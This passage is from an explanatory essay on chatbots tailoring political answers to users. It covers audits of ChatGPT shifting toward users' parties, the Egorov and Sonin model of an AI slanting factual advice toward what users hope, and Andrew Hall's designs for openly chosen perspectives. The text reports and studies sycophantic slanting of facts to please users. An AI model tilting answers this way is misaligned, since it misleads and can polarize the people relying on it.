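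The team repeated the audit a week after the election with 167 users. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports a similar but less certain shift toward the user's party, of 0.08 standard deviations (p = 0.07). Other changes were much larger. Before the election, 78 percent of answers to requests for voting advice had cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT. Afterwards none did, and ChatGPT named a better-matching candidate in 5.5 percent of such answers, up from 0.3 percent. Most of these candidates were Democrats, whatever the user's party. The questions were now about whom people should have voted for, which may explain part of the increase. Still, the product features a developer builds around a model seem able to change its political answers faster than feedback does.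 Both sets of results are preliminary.

Neither audit shows that training on feedback caused the tailoring. A model with memory can adjust to someone after a few conversations, without retraining. Feedback may teach a model to use its memory in ways people like. OpenAI said that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general effect.

### Advice that leans toward what people hope

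If models tailor their advice, the harm depends on whether users realize it. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) analyses an AI that knows more than its user about some fact and aims both to be accurate and to make the user feel well off. The AI therefore tilts its advice toward what the user would like to be true.

Suppose a rent cap would reduce new building by 10 percent. Ana hopes the figure is 0, and her landlord hopes it is 20. The AI gives each of them an answer halfway between the truth and their hope, so Ana hears 5 and the landlord hears 15. If both take the answer at face value, they now disagree by 10 points about a fact, even if they agreed before they asked. This simplified example is not Egorov and Sonin's model, but they find that people who underestimate this slant toward their hopes mistake it for information, which can polarize and radicalize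 them.

Suppose instead that Ana knows exactly how the AI tilts its answers. She can double the 5 and recover the truth. But if vague wording leaves her unsure of the AI's figure by a point either way, doubling it leaves her unsure of the truth by two points either way. In Egorov and Sonin's analysis, too, people who understand the tilt still learn less, because the AI's messages respond less to the facts.

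Egorov and Sonin find that political distortion is smaller when a person's hopes and prior beliefs coincide, and that it matters most when they diverge. This contradicts the usual worry about echo chambers, that people who already believe what they want to believe will be misled the most. In the example, where the true figure is 10, suppose that Ana takes answers at face value and expected 0, as she hoped. Hearing 5 brings her closer to the truth. If she had correctly feared that the figure was 10, the same answer would have moved her away from the truth. A chatbot may therefore do the most damage to people who have reluctantly accepted an unwelcome fact.

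This theoretical result concerns one adviser and one user, and doesn't cover what happens when developers retrain on the user's approval. But it exposes a weakness in the audits. A label such as "conservative Republican" gives a model information about both what someone wants and what they probably believe, so an audit that uses one can't separate the two effects. Egorov and Sonin propose varying wants and beliefs independently, which would show how much the AI responds to the facts even when researchers can't change the facts. In the example, changing only Ana's stated hope from 0 to 20 would move the answer from 5 to 15, so her hope must have half the weight and the truth the other half.

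### Letting users choose a slant openly

Andrew Hall argues in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* that chatbots should let people choose a political perspective openly instead of guessing which one they want. People who ask about politics may be undecided or just testing an idea, so a model that guesses from their tone or history will drift toward agreeing with them. His research with Westwood and Grimmer gives another reason for caution, because Democrats and Republicans both liked neutral answers most, though each group preferred its own side's answers to the other side's.

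Under federal guidance, developers should not build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. Hall points out that a company could respond by quietly tailoring answers or by offering users a visible choice. He built a prototype that first gives a neutral answer and then offers a menu of ideological perspectives.

Hall also sketches three designs and their drawbacks. A chatbot could invite people to read a partisan analysis after its ordinary answer, but few might accept. It could show answers from different sides together, but some people would find this tiresome, and someone has to decide which sides to include. Or people could pick a perspective before they start, but this is awkward when most conversations aren't political, and it might put them in an echo chamber. Political groups could write the perspectives themselves,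 which would make caricature less likely. He discloses that he receives consulting income from Meta and a16z crypto.

A visible choice would make the slant easier to recognize and discount. But Egorov and Sonin find that when users are better at doing so, the AI's advice can become less informative. The menu could also recreate the spiral within a single product if the developer trained each perspective, such as a conservative or progressive one, only on ratings from the people who chose it. To prevent this, the developer could leave those ratings out of training, or ask people from all sides whether each perspective represents its position fairly.
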